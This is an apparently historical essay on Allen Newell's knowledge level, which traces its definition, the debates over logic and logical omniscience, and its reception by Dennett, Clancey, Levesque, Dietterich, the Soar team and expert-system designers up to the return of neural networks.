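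Newell stood by his claim. *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* (Young and West, 2018) quotes his later book, in which he wrote that there is "nothing special about the knowledge level, in any foundational or philosophical sense", because engineers can build it out of the level below, as they can any other level. The status of the knowledge level therefore depends on the symbol level, which was less secure than he made it sound. In 1978 Bell had removed the program level from the hierarchy because it had proved awkward to include. It described what a machine does, whereas the other levels described its structure, and some machines had a second kind of program inside the register-transfer level. The knowledge level would meet Bell's standard even less well, since it describes no structure at all.

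Engineers know that a computer has a symbol level because they put it there, but the idea that people have one was a hypothesis. Newell and colleagues placed neural circuits where a computer has its registers, kept a symbol level above them, and held that a person can operate at the knowledge level only because of those symbols. Young and West trace Newell's belief that brains have such levels to Simon's parable of two watchmakers, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and whose unfinished watches fall apart whenever a customer interrupts. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, a watchmaker who works straight through will finish about one attempt in 23,000. One who first makes stable groups of ten parts will finish about nine groups in every ten attempts. Simon concluded that evolution, too, favours complex things made of stable parts. This is a good reason to expect brains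 to contain parts within parts. But the same language describes a single gear and a group of ten, so the watchmaker has not created a new level by Bell and Newell's own test.

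## 1980: what knowledge is and how a representation holds it

Newell held that every level has a definition in its own terms and another in terms of the level below, so he had to define knowledge without mentioning symbols. He defined it as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality.

Newell stressed that this defines knowledge by its function, not its physical form. Money is similar, since coins, notes and bank balances have little in common except what people can do with them.

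The definition also does not require knowledge to be true. Philosophers often describe knowledge as justified true belief, but AI researchers took it for granted that any body of knowledge would contain errors. In Newell's sense, a commuter who has not heard about a bus strike "knows" that the bus will take her home. Newell acknowledged that, by philosophers' standards, AI deals only with beliefs.

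### The observer and the agent

Suppose a man watches a colleague leave the office and wants to predict how she will drive home. He ascribes to her the goal of getting home and the knowledge that the bridge is closed and the tunnel leads home. He then applies the principle of rationality and predicts that she will take the tunnel.

Newell supposed that an observer like this is right about the agent, and asked what each of them physically has:

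| Person | What an observer ascribes | What is physically there |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Knowledge K (the bridge is closed, the tunnel leads home) and goal G (getting home) | A symbol system that selects her actions |
| The man watching | Knowledge that she has K and G | A symbol system that works out what someone with K and G would do |

Knowledge appears only in the middle column. The driver has a symbol system that lets her act as if she had K. The man is an agent too, so an observer could also ascribe to him his knowledge about her. Newell concluded that neither of them needs a physical structure that is the knowledge.

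People find this kind of prediction easy because they use themselves as the model. The man imagines wanting to reach her house, looks at the same roads and notes what he would do. He doesn't need a theory of how her mind works, because he uses his own to work out the route. But if there is a ferry he has never heard of, he will not predict that she takes it.

### Is the definition circular?

Newell defined knowledge as whatever makes the principle of rationality work, but the principle is about what an agent knows. If the driver goes to the closed bridge, an observer can explain the trip by saying either that she does not know about the closure or that she knows and wants to look at the repairs.

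Newell described the principle as a functional equation for knowledge. A single action is like one equation with two unknowns, knowledge and goals. Many combinations of the two could explain it, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. Several actions together can determine both, as adding x − y = 4 leaves only x = 7 and y = 3. They can also show that no combination fits, as adding x + 2y = 20 leaves no solution, in which case something in the account must be wrong.

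This works only if the unknowns stay the same from one equation to the next. Newell wrote that goals are relatively stable, and that adults can sometimes say what theirs are. He added that the agent's knowledge concerns surroundings that the observer can partly see. If the man saw his colleague read the closure notice, he has evidence other than her route of what she knows. If she still drives to the bridge every evening, although she wants only to get home, his description of her has failed.

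The definition therefore has content as long as the observer must use the same knowledge and goals for many predictions and may not change them whenever one fails.

The definition can also apply to very simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs to a machine, if one does so conservatively. One of his examples was a thermostat, which might believe that the room is too cold. Some philosophers objected that only a full human mind has mental qualities. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) replied that excluding simple cases was like leaving 0 and 1 out of the number system. Ascribing the belief to the thermostat lets us predict that the heating will come on, but we can predict this just as easily from a description of the switch.

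Kirsh (1983), in his Oxford doctoral thesis *Representation and Rationality*, rejected the objection that two observers might ascribe different knowledge to the same system, with nothing to show which is right. He proposed robustness as the test of whether a state is real, and argued that states of knowledge could be as robust as any in science.

### Why knowledge is not a list

Newell used a chess position to argue that an agent's knowledge is not just the list of facts stored in it. A player who wants to win might benefit from knowing whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can do so next move, and what changes if the bishop moves or the rook is taken. An observer can always think of another such question, so a finite list can't contain all the answers.

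Newell treated each basic link between a situation, a goal and an action as one element of knowledge. He argued that a table of all these elements would have to be infinite, so an agent must produce entries as it needs them. An intelligent agent produces mainly the relevant ones.

Newell considered the objection that the player and the position are both finite. He answered that an observer cannot set a limit in advance on what the player will work out, because that would require a model of the player's processing, which a knowledge-level description leaves out.

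This shows that the observer cannot find the limit, but a limit may still exist. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a finite but impossibly large table could list a best move for each. Addition supports Newell's case better. A child who learns the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying can add any two whole numbers. A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries, and no finite table could cover every pair of numbers.

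But the child has learned only a finite amount, so a finite list cannot hold all of a person's knowledge of addition. A finite structure together with a process for using it can. Newell concluded that knowledge requires both the structure and the process.

Kirsh thought that the open-endedness of some tasks limited what researchers could learn by studying knowledge. In vision or muscular coordination, the task restricts what a system needs to know. But when a person deliberates about what to do, almost anything might become relevant, so a researcher cannot specify the necessary knowledge in advance.

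### Representation as knowledge plus access

Two different symbol systems can have the same knowledge, which is a good reason not to equate knowledge with the whole system, even if knowledge needs both a structure and a process. Newell's slogan for this was "representation equals knowledge plus access."

Two telephone directories could list the same million people with one number each, one sorted by name and the other by number. If a directory is sorted by what a clerk is looking up, the clerk can open it in the middle, see which half contains the entry, and repeat with that half, which takes at most 20 checks. Otherwise the clerk has to read the entries one by one, which takes about 500,000 checks on average.

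| Question | Ordered by name | Ordered by number |
|---|---|---|
| What is Mike's number? | At most 20 checks | About 500,000 checks |
| Whose number is 321-2222? | About 500,000 checks | At most 20 checks |

At one check a second, one directory takes 20 seconds to search and the other takes nearly six days. Both directories hold the same knowledge, because a clerk with enough time could answer every question from either. They differ in what Newell called the profile of computational costs.

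Logical sentences can differ in the same way. Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, gave several definitions of when one block is above another in a pile, all logically equivalent for any finite number of blocks. One works upwards from the lower block and is useful for listing everything above it, while another works downwards from the upper block and is useful for listing everything below it.

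Newell also used the slogan to sort his colleagues' achievements. He considered MYCIN mainly a contribution to knowledge, because it captured what medical experts knew and used a familiar method to reason with it. He considered Hans Berliner's improvement to his backgammon program mainly a contribution to the symbol level, because it dealt with the harm done by sudden jumps in how the program scored positions and added nothing to what researchers knew about backgammon.

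Missing knowledge can be hard to tell from slow access. If a clerk has a minute to find the name that goes with a caller's number, the name-ordered directory is almost useless. Someone who saw only that minute might conclude that the clerk did not have the information. Newell's test was whether the existing structures and processes could produce the right action with any amount of processing. When programmers say that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of extra running time would help.

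Newell said his theory defined what a representation is but did not explain how to design a good one. Kirsh likewise found no simple way to get from what a system knows to how it accesses that knowledge.

### Knowing everything that follows

Under Newell's test, if unlimited processing is allowed, an agent that knows some statements also knows everything that follows from them (their logical closure). Newell accepted this, although he knew that philosophers had repeatedly rejected the idea because no person knows all the consequences of what they know.

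For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. This follows from ordinary arithmetic, but most people who know arithmetic do not know it. If a woman wants a $100 prize for naming the factors, the principle of rationality predicts that she will name them at once. Philosophers call the problem logical omniscience. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* describes its extreme form, in which every agent knows every tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone), however long.

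Newell replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is poor at predicting whether a person will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will conclude from new mathematical axioms after a short time. It is good at predicting that a man can find his own bedroom, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures.

He realised that this could sound like an all-purpose excuse. He answered that AI had a second approximation, the symbol level, to explain the failures. If the woman looks for the factors of 8,051 by dividing by each prime number in turn, at ten seconds a division, she will need nearly four minutes to find the factor 83, which is the 23rd prime. Describing her search in this way gives a much better prediction than "at once".

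The defence works when an observer knows the agent's method. By 1980 researchers had good models of how people solved some puzzles, but not of how they thought in general. Newell's reply explains why a counterexample need not refute the theory, but an observer cannot use it to judge in advance when to trust a knowledge-level prediction.

Contradictions are a worse problem. Suppose the woman believes that a meeting is only on Tuesday and, because of an old diary entry, that it is only on Wednesday. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so by logical closure she knows that the moon is made of cheese. She would get no closer to that conclusion with more time to think, so logical closure is not an idealised version of her reasoning. Newell mentioned contradictions as a difficulty for logic as a representation, but they are also a difficulty for his use of logical closure.

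Newell also gave observers a more modest rule, to ascribe whatever they themselves could learn from the structure. Observers who follow it avoid ascribing every remote consequence. But an observer who can factor 8,051 would ascribe more knowledge to the woman than one who cannot, which fits badly with Newell's insistence that levels are not just a point of view.

Later logicians built limits into the definition of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compared four approaches. One counts a consequence as known only if the agent is aware of it, and another only if the agent's algorithm can compute it. A third specifies directly which sentences the agent knows, and the fourth lets the agent treat logically impossible situations as possible. The four are equally expressive in some settings but not in others, especially when probability is involved. Newell's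 definition is simpler, but anyone who uses it has to turn to the symbol level to explain ordinary failures of reasoning.

### What logic is for

Newell used the distinction between knowledge and representation to settle the dispute over logic. In his view, logic was the right tool for analysing what an agent knows, whatever representation the agent uses. Saying exactly what knowledge a map or a chess diagram contains means saying what follows from it.

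Logic, however, was only one of many candidate representations for an agent to reason with. Its advantage was that researchers understood the whole system, both the sentences and the rules of inference. With English or pictures, they had the data but could not yet write down the processes people use to understand it. Logic's disadvantages included slow processing, as the resolution provers had shown.

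Newell applied this verdict to a new textbook by Nils Nilsson. He approved of Nilsson's use of first-order logic as a common language for discussing representations, but thought it "just wrong" to tie the introduction of logic so closely to resolution, as if logic's main use were in problem-solving programs.

Newell had already put a stronger version of this claim to John McCarthy at a 1977 panel, recorded in *Knowledge Representation* (Bobrow, Hendrix and colleagues, 1977). He proposed that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge, not one for intelligent agents to reason with. By Newell's account, McCarthy "denied it flat out".

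McCarthy's writings from that year are more qualified. In his written answers for the panel (Bobrow and McCarthy, 1977, *Panel Questions*), he expected a program to convert most information into more specialised forms before using it. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he also separated the use of logic to study knowledge from its use inside a program. He wanted a large system to hold some facts as logical sentences, others in forms that were faster to use, and sometimes the same fact in both. For example, a ball player's habit of watching the ball is built into his "program", but he also needs it as a sentence to pass on the advice.

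McCarthy wanted machines to reason with logic because a fact written as a sentence can serve many purposes its author never considered. In 1990 he still expected specialised methods of inference to be needed only temporarily. But Newell accepted in 1980 that an agent could certainly use logic with a theorem prover. By then they disagreed mostly about how much of an agent's reasoning should use logic.

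### Pat, Mike and Mary

One of McCarthy's test problems illustrates the disagreement. A program is told that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number but report that it does not know whether Pat knows Mary's number.

The obvious translation into logic gets this wrong. McCarthy's draft *Concepts as objects* (1977) starts from two statements:

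telephone(Mary) = telephone(Mike)

knows(Pat, telephone(Mike))

Logic lets us replace a term with an equal one. If Pat knows Mike's telephone number and Mary has the same number, we can derive knows(Pat, telephone(Mary)), even though Pat may not know that Mary and Mike share a telephone. The same replacement is harmless for dialling, because anyone who dials Mike's number also dials Mary's.

McCarthy solved this by distinguishing a number from the concept of a number. Dialling involves the number, while knowing involves a concept such as "Mike's telephone number". The concept of Mike's number differs from the concept of Mary's even if the digits are the same, so one can no longer replace the other in a statement about what someone knows.

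Newell thought a simple model removed the difficulty. In this model, the program represents Pat as an agent with a separate store of knowledge. The store has an entry for Mike's number, and the program has no information about an entry for Mary's. The program can therefore distinguish what Pat knows from what is true.

The model is harder to build if the program knows only that Pat has either Mike's number or his address, because no single model of Pat's store can represent that. Newell answered that this was no different from knowing that a box is painted either red or blue inside. In such cases, he said, the program needs a description of the model instead of one particular model.

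That answer is a large concession, because logic is good at describing things with "either" and "or". Moore illustrated this with three blocks in a row. The first is green, the third is blue, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. A green block must still be next to one that is not green, because if the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it is not, the first block is next to it. Moore knew of no AI system outside formal logic that could reason this way.

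His claim was partly a matter of definition, since he was willing to call any system with these abilities a logic. A program could also solve the puzzle by building two models, one for each case, and checking both. But with 20 blocks of unknown colour in the middle, it would have more than a million models to check, even if it considered only whether each block was green. A general argument is much shorter. Going along the row from the green end, the first block that is not green must be next to a green one.

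Moore agreed with Newell about logic as a tool for analysis, but thought Newell had misread the failures of the 1960s. In Moore's view, the theorem provers failed because they lacked control over which inferences to make. The rule that x is less than y if x + 1 is less than y shows why control matters. A prover that works backwards from the question of whether 2 is less than 9 will try to prove that 3 is less than 9, then 4, and may never stop. If it works forwards from the fact that 2 is less than 9, using only whole numbers from zero up, it derives that 1 and 0 are less than 9 and then stops. In Newell's terms, the lack of control is a fault in access, and it can be repaired without giving up logic.

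### Explaining a mind by smaller minds

When people mix the knowledge and symbol levels to predict one another's behaviour, they allow for forgetting. They also assume that a friend will see an implication only after thinking it through, and will think less clearly in a hurry. Newell found these mixed descriptions untidy but often better at prediction than a pure knowledge-level description.

Programmers also mix the levels when they describe parts of a program as if each were an agent. A designer might say that the dashboard box contains a traffic module that knows which roads are closed and tells the route planner. The modules of the speech program Hearsay-II were called "knowledge sources", each with its own subject, such as grammar or the sounds of speech. Talking this way lets a designer specify what a part should do before working out how.

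Such a module could become a homunculus, as representation had in the talk about the checkerboard. A module that "knows how to get home" would need all the intelligence the box was supposed to have. Newell answered that the designer of a working program must replace every such description with data structures and processes. The parts become simpler as the designer does this. The traffic module may end up as a few lines of code that compare a name with each entry in a list.

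It can still be useful to say that those few lines "know" the bridge is closed, because their goal and surroundings are so limited. They handle one kind of query, and the designer decides which queries reach them. If the planner could also query them about whether a closed bridge was safe to walk across, the description would no longer fit.

A programmer who leaves a homunculus in the design will find out when the program fails to run. A psychologist can make the same mistake by explaining a decision with an inner "executive" that knows what matters, and may not notice it until somebody tries to build that executive.

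## 1982–1993: how others tested and used the knowledge level

Newell had presented the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis, but few people tested it as one. Over the next decade, philosophers and psychologists argued about what levels are, while AI researchers used the knowledge level to specify knowledge bases, classify learning programs and design expert systems.

### Dennett's intentional stance

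The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An observer can take the physical stance and calculate from the voltages in the computer's circuits, or take the design stance and assume that the program works as its programmers intended. A much quicker way is to take the intentional stance and assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move.

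Dennett's instructions, which Young and West quote from his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, are close to Newell's. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Newell wrote that he and Dennett were trying to describe "exactly the same class of systems", but he could not accept that the level depends on someone choosing to view the system in a certain way.

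Dennett and Newell also commented on each other's work. Dennett's 1986 commentary on Newell was titled "Is there an autonomous 'knowledge level'?" In 1988, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a discussion of Dennett's book, and Newell returned to the comparison in his contribution, *The intentional stance and the knowledge level*.

Dennett thought that people were free to take the intentional stance or not, but that they could not ascribe whatever they liked. He concluded that the stance works because there is a real pattern in human behaviour. To show this, he imagined Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. A woman learns on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can make the same prediction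 only by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

He also had an answer to the problem of the stone that "wants" to stay where it is. His own example was a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to remain in the lecture hall. The description is useless because it predicts nothing we did not already expect.

Dennett and Newell were therefore closer on whether the level is real than the word "stance" suggests, and they differed more about what must underlie it. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, while Newell held that only a symbol system could support a knowledge level.

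Young and West defend a more modest version of Newell's claim, in which the knowledge level is real only in contexts where the conditions that make it work reliably hold. This fits Newell's admission that knowledge-level predictions often fail. But unless someone can state those conditions in advance, any failed prediction can be explained as a case where they didn't hold.

### Schemes that do not line up

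Three other theorists proposed levels that look much like Newell's:

| Newell (1982) | Marr (1982) | Pylyshyn (1984) | Anderson (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge level | Computational theory | Semantic level | Rational level |
| Symbol level | Representation and algorithm | Symbol level | Algorithm level |
| Register-transfer level and below | Hardware implementation | Physical level | Implementation and biological levels |

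David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, explained his levels with a cash register. The computational theory covers what the register does, which is add prices, and why adding is right. For example, the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The algorithm might be to add the digits from the right and carry. The hardware might be gears or transistors.

Newell's knowledge level describes a whole agent, while a computational theory in Marr's sense can describe something without goals or beliefs, such as a cash register or the part of the visual system that finds edges. Marr's three questions can also all apply within one of Newell's levels. For example, an engineer can ask what an adding circuit computes, by what steps, and what it is made of, without reaching the symbol level.

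The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn separated levels by the vocabulary needed to state their laws. His semantic level, which is close to Newell's knowledge level, explains behaviour by what a person's representations are about. Pylyshyn also proposed an experimental test for the fixed machinery of the mind. If changing people's beliefs can alter a process in a way that makes sense given those beliefs, the process is not part of that machinery. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Knowledge therefore does not explain how the lines look. Newell had no comparable experiment for finding where knowledge-level explanations stop applying.

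John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, started from the assumption that evolution has adapted the mind to its surroundings. In a rational analysis, the researcher specifies a goal, the structure of the environment and the costs of processing, calculates the best behaviour, and checks whether people behave that way. Suppose that retrieving a memory costs C, that it brings a gain of G if the person needs it, and that the probability of needing it is p. Looking for it is worthwhile only if

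pG > C

so with a gain of 10 and a cost of 1, memories with less than a 10% chance of being useful are not worth looking for. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler found that the chance of a word appearing in a *New York Times* headline falls with the time since it last appeared, along much the same kind of curve as human forgetting. On this account, forgetting is a sensible response to a world in which old information is less likely to be needed.

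Newell's agent never loses knowledge, so for him forgetting belongs to the symbol level, whereas Anderson explained it at his top level. Anderson also looked for the best behaviour, while Newell's principle of rationality selects any action that leads to a goal. The four approaches in the top row of the table all leave out mechanism, but they do not always give the same explanation.

### Clancey's objection

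William Clancey, who had worked with MYCIN, thought AI researchers had misunderstood what knowledge-level descriptions describe. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), he argued that they are an observer's descriptions of an agent together with its surroundings. He did not think knowledge was a substance that an expert stores and a programmer can extract.

He compared such descriptions with the diagnosis of tennis elbow. The condition results from a long history of interaction between a person and their surroundings, so neither alone explains it. Another example was a Stanford computer that crashed every autumn when the first rain wet the telephone lines, which then sent it many spurious signals. Replacing circuit boards would not have helped. Similarly, a rule such as "this doctor checks for the most dangerous infection first" summarises what the doctor does with patients, instruments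 and colleagues over many cases.

Clancey could find support in Newell, who had also denied that an agent's knowledge is a physical structure inside it. But Clancey then took what he called "a much bolder leap", claiming that representations exist only where someone can perceive them, in speech, drawings, programs or talking silently to oneself. He also claimed that the brain does not work by retrieving stored representations, which contradicted Newell's view that people are physical symbol systems.

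Sandberg and Wielinga (1991), in *How Situated Is Cognition?*, replied that Clancey and others who stressed the agent's situation were "throwing out the baby with the bath water". They thought that few researchers had taken cognitive models as literal descriptions of structures in the head. Clancey (1992) refuted that historical claim in *Representations of Knowing* with a long series of quotations from researchers who had taken the models literally, including Newell and Simon's "strong premonition" in 1972 that human programs are organised much like their own.

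Clancey's own example of tennis elbow offers a better reply. Explaining the injury requires mentioning years of tennis, but the patient also has a damaged tendon, which a doctor can find without watching the patient play. Similarly, a doctor's experience with patients could leave lasting structures in the doctor's brain, even if no list of rules describes those structures well. Knowing that an observer wrote the description does not show what the structures are, so it is not evidence for or against stored symbols.

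### TELL and ASK

Many AI researchers wanted a specification of what a program should know, which they could write without deciding whether levels are real. In *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation*, Levesque (1984) defined a knowledge base by what users can tell it and ask it, and ignored the structures inside. A user who sees only the answers cannot know whether the program uses clauses, frames or something else.

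One way to make this precise is to treat the knowledge base as a set, k, of all the situations that are possible as far as it knows. The two operations on a sentence s are then:

- TELL(k, s) keeps only the situations in k in which s is true.
- ASK(k, s) gives "yes" if s is true in every situation in k, "no" if s is false in every one, and "unknown" otherwise.

Suppose the crossings are a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry, and each may be open or closed. At first there are 2³ = 8 possible situations.

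| Operation | Answer | Situations left |
|---|---|---|
| TELL: the bridge is closed | | 4 |
| TELL: the tunnel or the ferry is closed, or both | | 3 |
| ASK: is the tunnel closed? | Unknown | 3 |
| ASK: is any crossing closed that you do not know to be closed? | Yes | 3 |
| TELL: the ferry is open | | 1 |
| ASK: is the tunnel closed? | Yes | 1 |

The fourth line is a question about both the knowledge base and the crossings. The answer is "yes" because the tunnel or the ferry, or both, must be closed, but the knowledge base does not determine which. Levesque extended both operations to sentences of this kind.

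His main technical result was that the knowledge base can still store everything in ordinary first-order logic. For example, suppose it contains only the fact that the bridge is closed, and a user adds, "You already know about every closed crossing." The knowledge base can store this as "The only closed crossing is the bridge", which does not mention knowledge. It can then infer that the tunnel and the ferry are open.

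The definition makes the knowledge base logically omniscient, since it must answer "yes" to every consequence of its knowledge. No program can do this for all of first-order logic, which is undecidable, so a programmer must restrict the language or accept that the program will never answer some questions. Levesque also left out goals and actions, so his work made Newell's idea of knowledge precise without testing the principle of rationality. In *The Logic of Knowledge Bases*, Levesque and Lakemeyer (2022) extended the approach to default assumptions, actions and more manageable forms of reasoning.

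### Which programs learn something new?

In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) used Newell's idea to distinguish learning something new from merely getting faster with practice. He later rewrote the argument completely to remove what he called imprecision and confusion. In the new version, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, he imagined giving a program unlimited computing time before deciding what it knows. The program has learned at the knowledge level only if the resulting description of its knowledge changes. He also asked whether an observer could predict the program's behaviour from its knowledge, its inputs and the principle of rationality.

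| Type of learning | Does it add knowledge? | Can an observer predict it at the knowledge level? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level | No | Yes |
| Determined knowledge-level | Yes | Yes |
| Non-determined knowledge-level | Yes | No |

Dietterich's example of symbol-level learning was a program that decides whether one object can safely go on top of another. It starts with a theory from which it can slowly prove the answer for any pair. Given an object with a volume of 3 and a density of 2, and another with a volume of 5 and a density of 4, it proves that the first can go on the second. It then generalises the proof into a shortcut, which is to multiply each object's volume by its density and check that the top one has the lower result, as 6 is lower than 20. The shortcut saves time, but it covers only cases the program could already solve.

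The second type includes a simple database in the programming language Prolog. A user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. The program can show that Socrates is mortal but not that Homer is. When the user adds that Homer is a man, the program can show that Homer is mortal too. The program has gained knowledge, and anyone who knows what the user typed can predict the new answer.

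Ross Quinlan's program ID3 belongs to the third type because it works out general rules from examples. Suppose objects are red or black, small or large, and square or circular. Given a small red square labelled pretty, ID3 produces the rule "everything is pretty". When it is then given a large black square labelled ugly, it changes the rule to "red things are pretty and black things are ugly".

Nothing in the two examples requires that rule. With eight kinds of object, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to call each one pretty or ugly. Of these, 64 fit the examples, and half of those make a large black circle ugly. ID3 classifies it as ugly because of what researchers call its bias, here toward the smallest decision tree that fits its examples. This bias does not settle every case, because a tree that tests size would be just as small as one that tests colour, and the two would classify a small black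 circle differently. To predict ID3's answer, an observer has to look at how the program builds its trees, which is a symbol-level matter.

This type of learning goes beyond the information given, so Dietterich concluded that the knowledge level cannot account for an important part of intelligence. One possible remedy was a principle of plausible rationality, probably based on probability theory, for deciding which new beliefs an agent should adopt. The other was to look for methods that work well in particular kinds of environment.

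Leslie Valiant's 1984 standard of "probably approximately correct" learning took the second approach. Suppose that the right rule is one of 1,000 candidates and a program picks any candidate that fits all 94 of its randomly drawn examples. A rule that is wrong more than 10% of the time has less than a 0.9⁹⁴ chance, about 1 in 20,000, of fitting them all. Even if the other 999 rules are all that bad, the chance that any of them fits is below 5%. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the program's rule is right at least 90% of the time, provided that later cases come from the same source. We can tell from this calculation how good the rule is likely to be, but not which rule the program will choose.

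Dietterich also found that the type of learning can depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. A program called LEX learned which methods to try first on calculus problems. LEX as a whole only got faster, because it could already solve every solvable problem with enough time. But the part that recommended methods gained knowledge, since at first it could make no recommendations. Both descriptions are correct for their own boundaries, so this does not make the knowledge level imaginary, but the question "Has this machine learned anything?" may have no single answer.

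### Soar as an approximation

In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989), Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird used the knowledge level to define intelligence. They called a system intelligent to the degree that it approximates an ideal agent that uses everything it knows for every goal. No physical machine can do this perfectly over a wide range of goals, because its time and other resources are limited. They treated generality, the range of goals and knowledge a system can have, separately. Oddly, this means a thermostat could be perfectly intelligent, though with very little generality.

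They then examined how well Soar approximated the ideal. Suppose that Soar controls the dashboard box and must choose between the bridge and the tunnel:

1. Every rule in its long-term memory that matches the situation acts at once, and this repeats until no more rules match. Some rules add preferences, such as that a choice is acceptable or better than another.
2. A fixed procedure reads the preferences. If they determine a choice, Soar makes it.
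3. If both crossings are acceptable and neither is better, Soar has reached an impasse. It creates a subgoal to resolve it and might, for example, simulate both journeys and find that the tunnel is ten minutes faster.
4. Soar now prefers the tunnel. A process called chunking stores a new rule that will produce this preference in similar situations.

An ideal agent would have chosen the tunnel immediately. Soar already had the knowledge to work out which route was faster, but it applied that knowledge to the decision only after it reached an impasse and ran a search.

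Rosenbloom and colleagues examined three kinds of knowledge. They found that Soar dealt adequately with procedural knowledge, which covers what actions it can take and when and how to take them. They admitted that they had partly designed Soar to do this. "Significant questions" remained about episodic knowledge, which concerns what has happened in the agent's past, and declarative knowledge, which concerns what is true in the world. They traced these problems mainly to their decision to make chunking Soar's only way to learn.

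Chunking turns anything in the original situation that helped produce the result into a condition of the new rule. If Soar reads that Mike's number is 321-2222 and simply copies it, the number becomes one of those conditions. Soar can then use the rule when it sees the number again, but not when somebody asks for Mike's number.

By 1987 the team had found a way around this. Soar builds the number itself, for instance by trying the digits 0 to 9 in each place, and uses the written number only to decide which digits it prefers. Chunking ignores such preferences when it collects conditions, so the new rule's only condition is the question about Mike. This works, but it fits the design awkwardly. Chunking ignores preferences because they are supposed to affect only how fast Soar reaches a result, but here they determine whether the result is correct.

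Dietterich similarly judged that chunking by itself could only make Soar faster, though with outside input it could also help Soar store new facts. To generalise as ID3 did, Soar would need another mechanism to supply a bias. Laird's group later gave Soar separate memories for facts and for past events, which suggests that chunking alone had not been enough.

### Designing expert systems

Expert-system designers had a more practical use for the knowledge level. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. This order kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but no rule stated that children are rarely alcoholics. Anyone who rearranged the conditions could lose that knowledge without noticing.

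Clancey therefore wanted designers to separate a system's model of its subject from its procedure for reasoning about it. He called the study of the model's content "knowledge-level analysis" and considered the choice between rules and frames secondary. In 1985 he had shown that many expert systems followed the same pattern, which he called heuristic classification. MYCIN, for instance, could abstract a very low white-cell count into a weakened immune system, match that with a broad class of infection, and refine the class to a particular bacterium. A program that recommended books went from facts about a reader to a type of person, then a type of book, and finally a title.

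B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University proposed a set of generic tasks, each with its own form of knowledge and method of inference. In hierarchical classification, for example, a medical program first looks for evidence of liver disease in general. If it finds some, it considers the main types of liver disease, and then the subtypes of any that fit. The designer therefore knows from the start to ask the expert for a tree of diseases and the evidence for each.

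KADS, a European project in which Wielinga and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam played a leading part, described expertise in four layers. The domain layer holds facts about the subject, and the inference layer holds steps such as "abstract" and "match". The task layer puts the steps in order, and the strategy layer chooses between tasks. A designer who had used the inference and task layers to diagnose patients could in principle reuse them to diagnose engines.

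Chandrasekaran was more doubtful about separating facts from their use. He and Tom Bylander argued that the knowledge a system needs, and the form it should take, depend strongly on the problem and the method. If so, a designer cannot first write down everything an expert knows and then decide how to use it, although Newell's separation of knowledge from representation might suggest that this is possible.

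These models also have parts and an order of work, although Newell had denied that an agent has any internal structure at the knowledge level. *The Knowledge Level Hypothesis*, a later discussion of modelling methods, describes this change as a "two step rationality", an idea it credits to Walter Van de Velde. The designer first chooses a structure, such as generate-and-test, and then fills it with knowledge. This makes the principle of rationality easier to apply, but Newell would have assigned the choice of method to the symbol level. The usefulness of KADS is therefore only weak evidence for his hypothesis, though it is good evidence that designers should analyse content before writing code.

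### Newell looks back

By the early 1990s the knowledge level was part of the field's basic vocabulary. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, began a list of five foundational issues with the claim that the core of AI should start from knowledge-level theories. Newell assessed the idea himself in *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), an eight-page article published after his death in July 1992.

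According to Basden, Newell admitted in a later article that his original article could have been clearer. In the same later article, Newell complained that nobody had taken seriously his claim that the knowledge level was real. The computer scientist Daniel Bobrow reported that Newell's "principal surprise (and regret)" was that nobody had worked out the approach in technical detail.

This was a little unfair to Levesque and Dietterich, who had each worked out part of it. But Levesque's account left out goals, and Dietterich showed that the principle of rationality could not predict what a program like ID3 would learn. In 1990 Levesque and Philip Cohen published a logic that combined beliefs, goals and actions, but they used it to define intention, not to test Newell's principle. The designers who used the knowledge level most had little reason to test it, because a KADS model is just as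 useful if the knowledge level is only a convenient way to organise a project.

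## 1981–1993: neural networks return and dispute the symbol level

In his 1983 history, Newell noted a "new connectionism" and traced it to David Marr's work on vision in the mid-1970s. He also saw that it differed greatly from AI's existing parallel programs. In the speech program Hearsay-II, for example, each process handled symbols, whereas the new networks were supposed to have millions of elements that exchanged continuous signals and were too simple to have symbols of their own.

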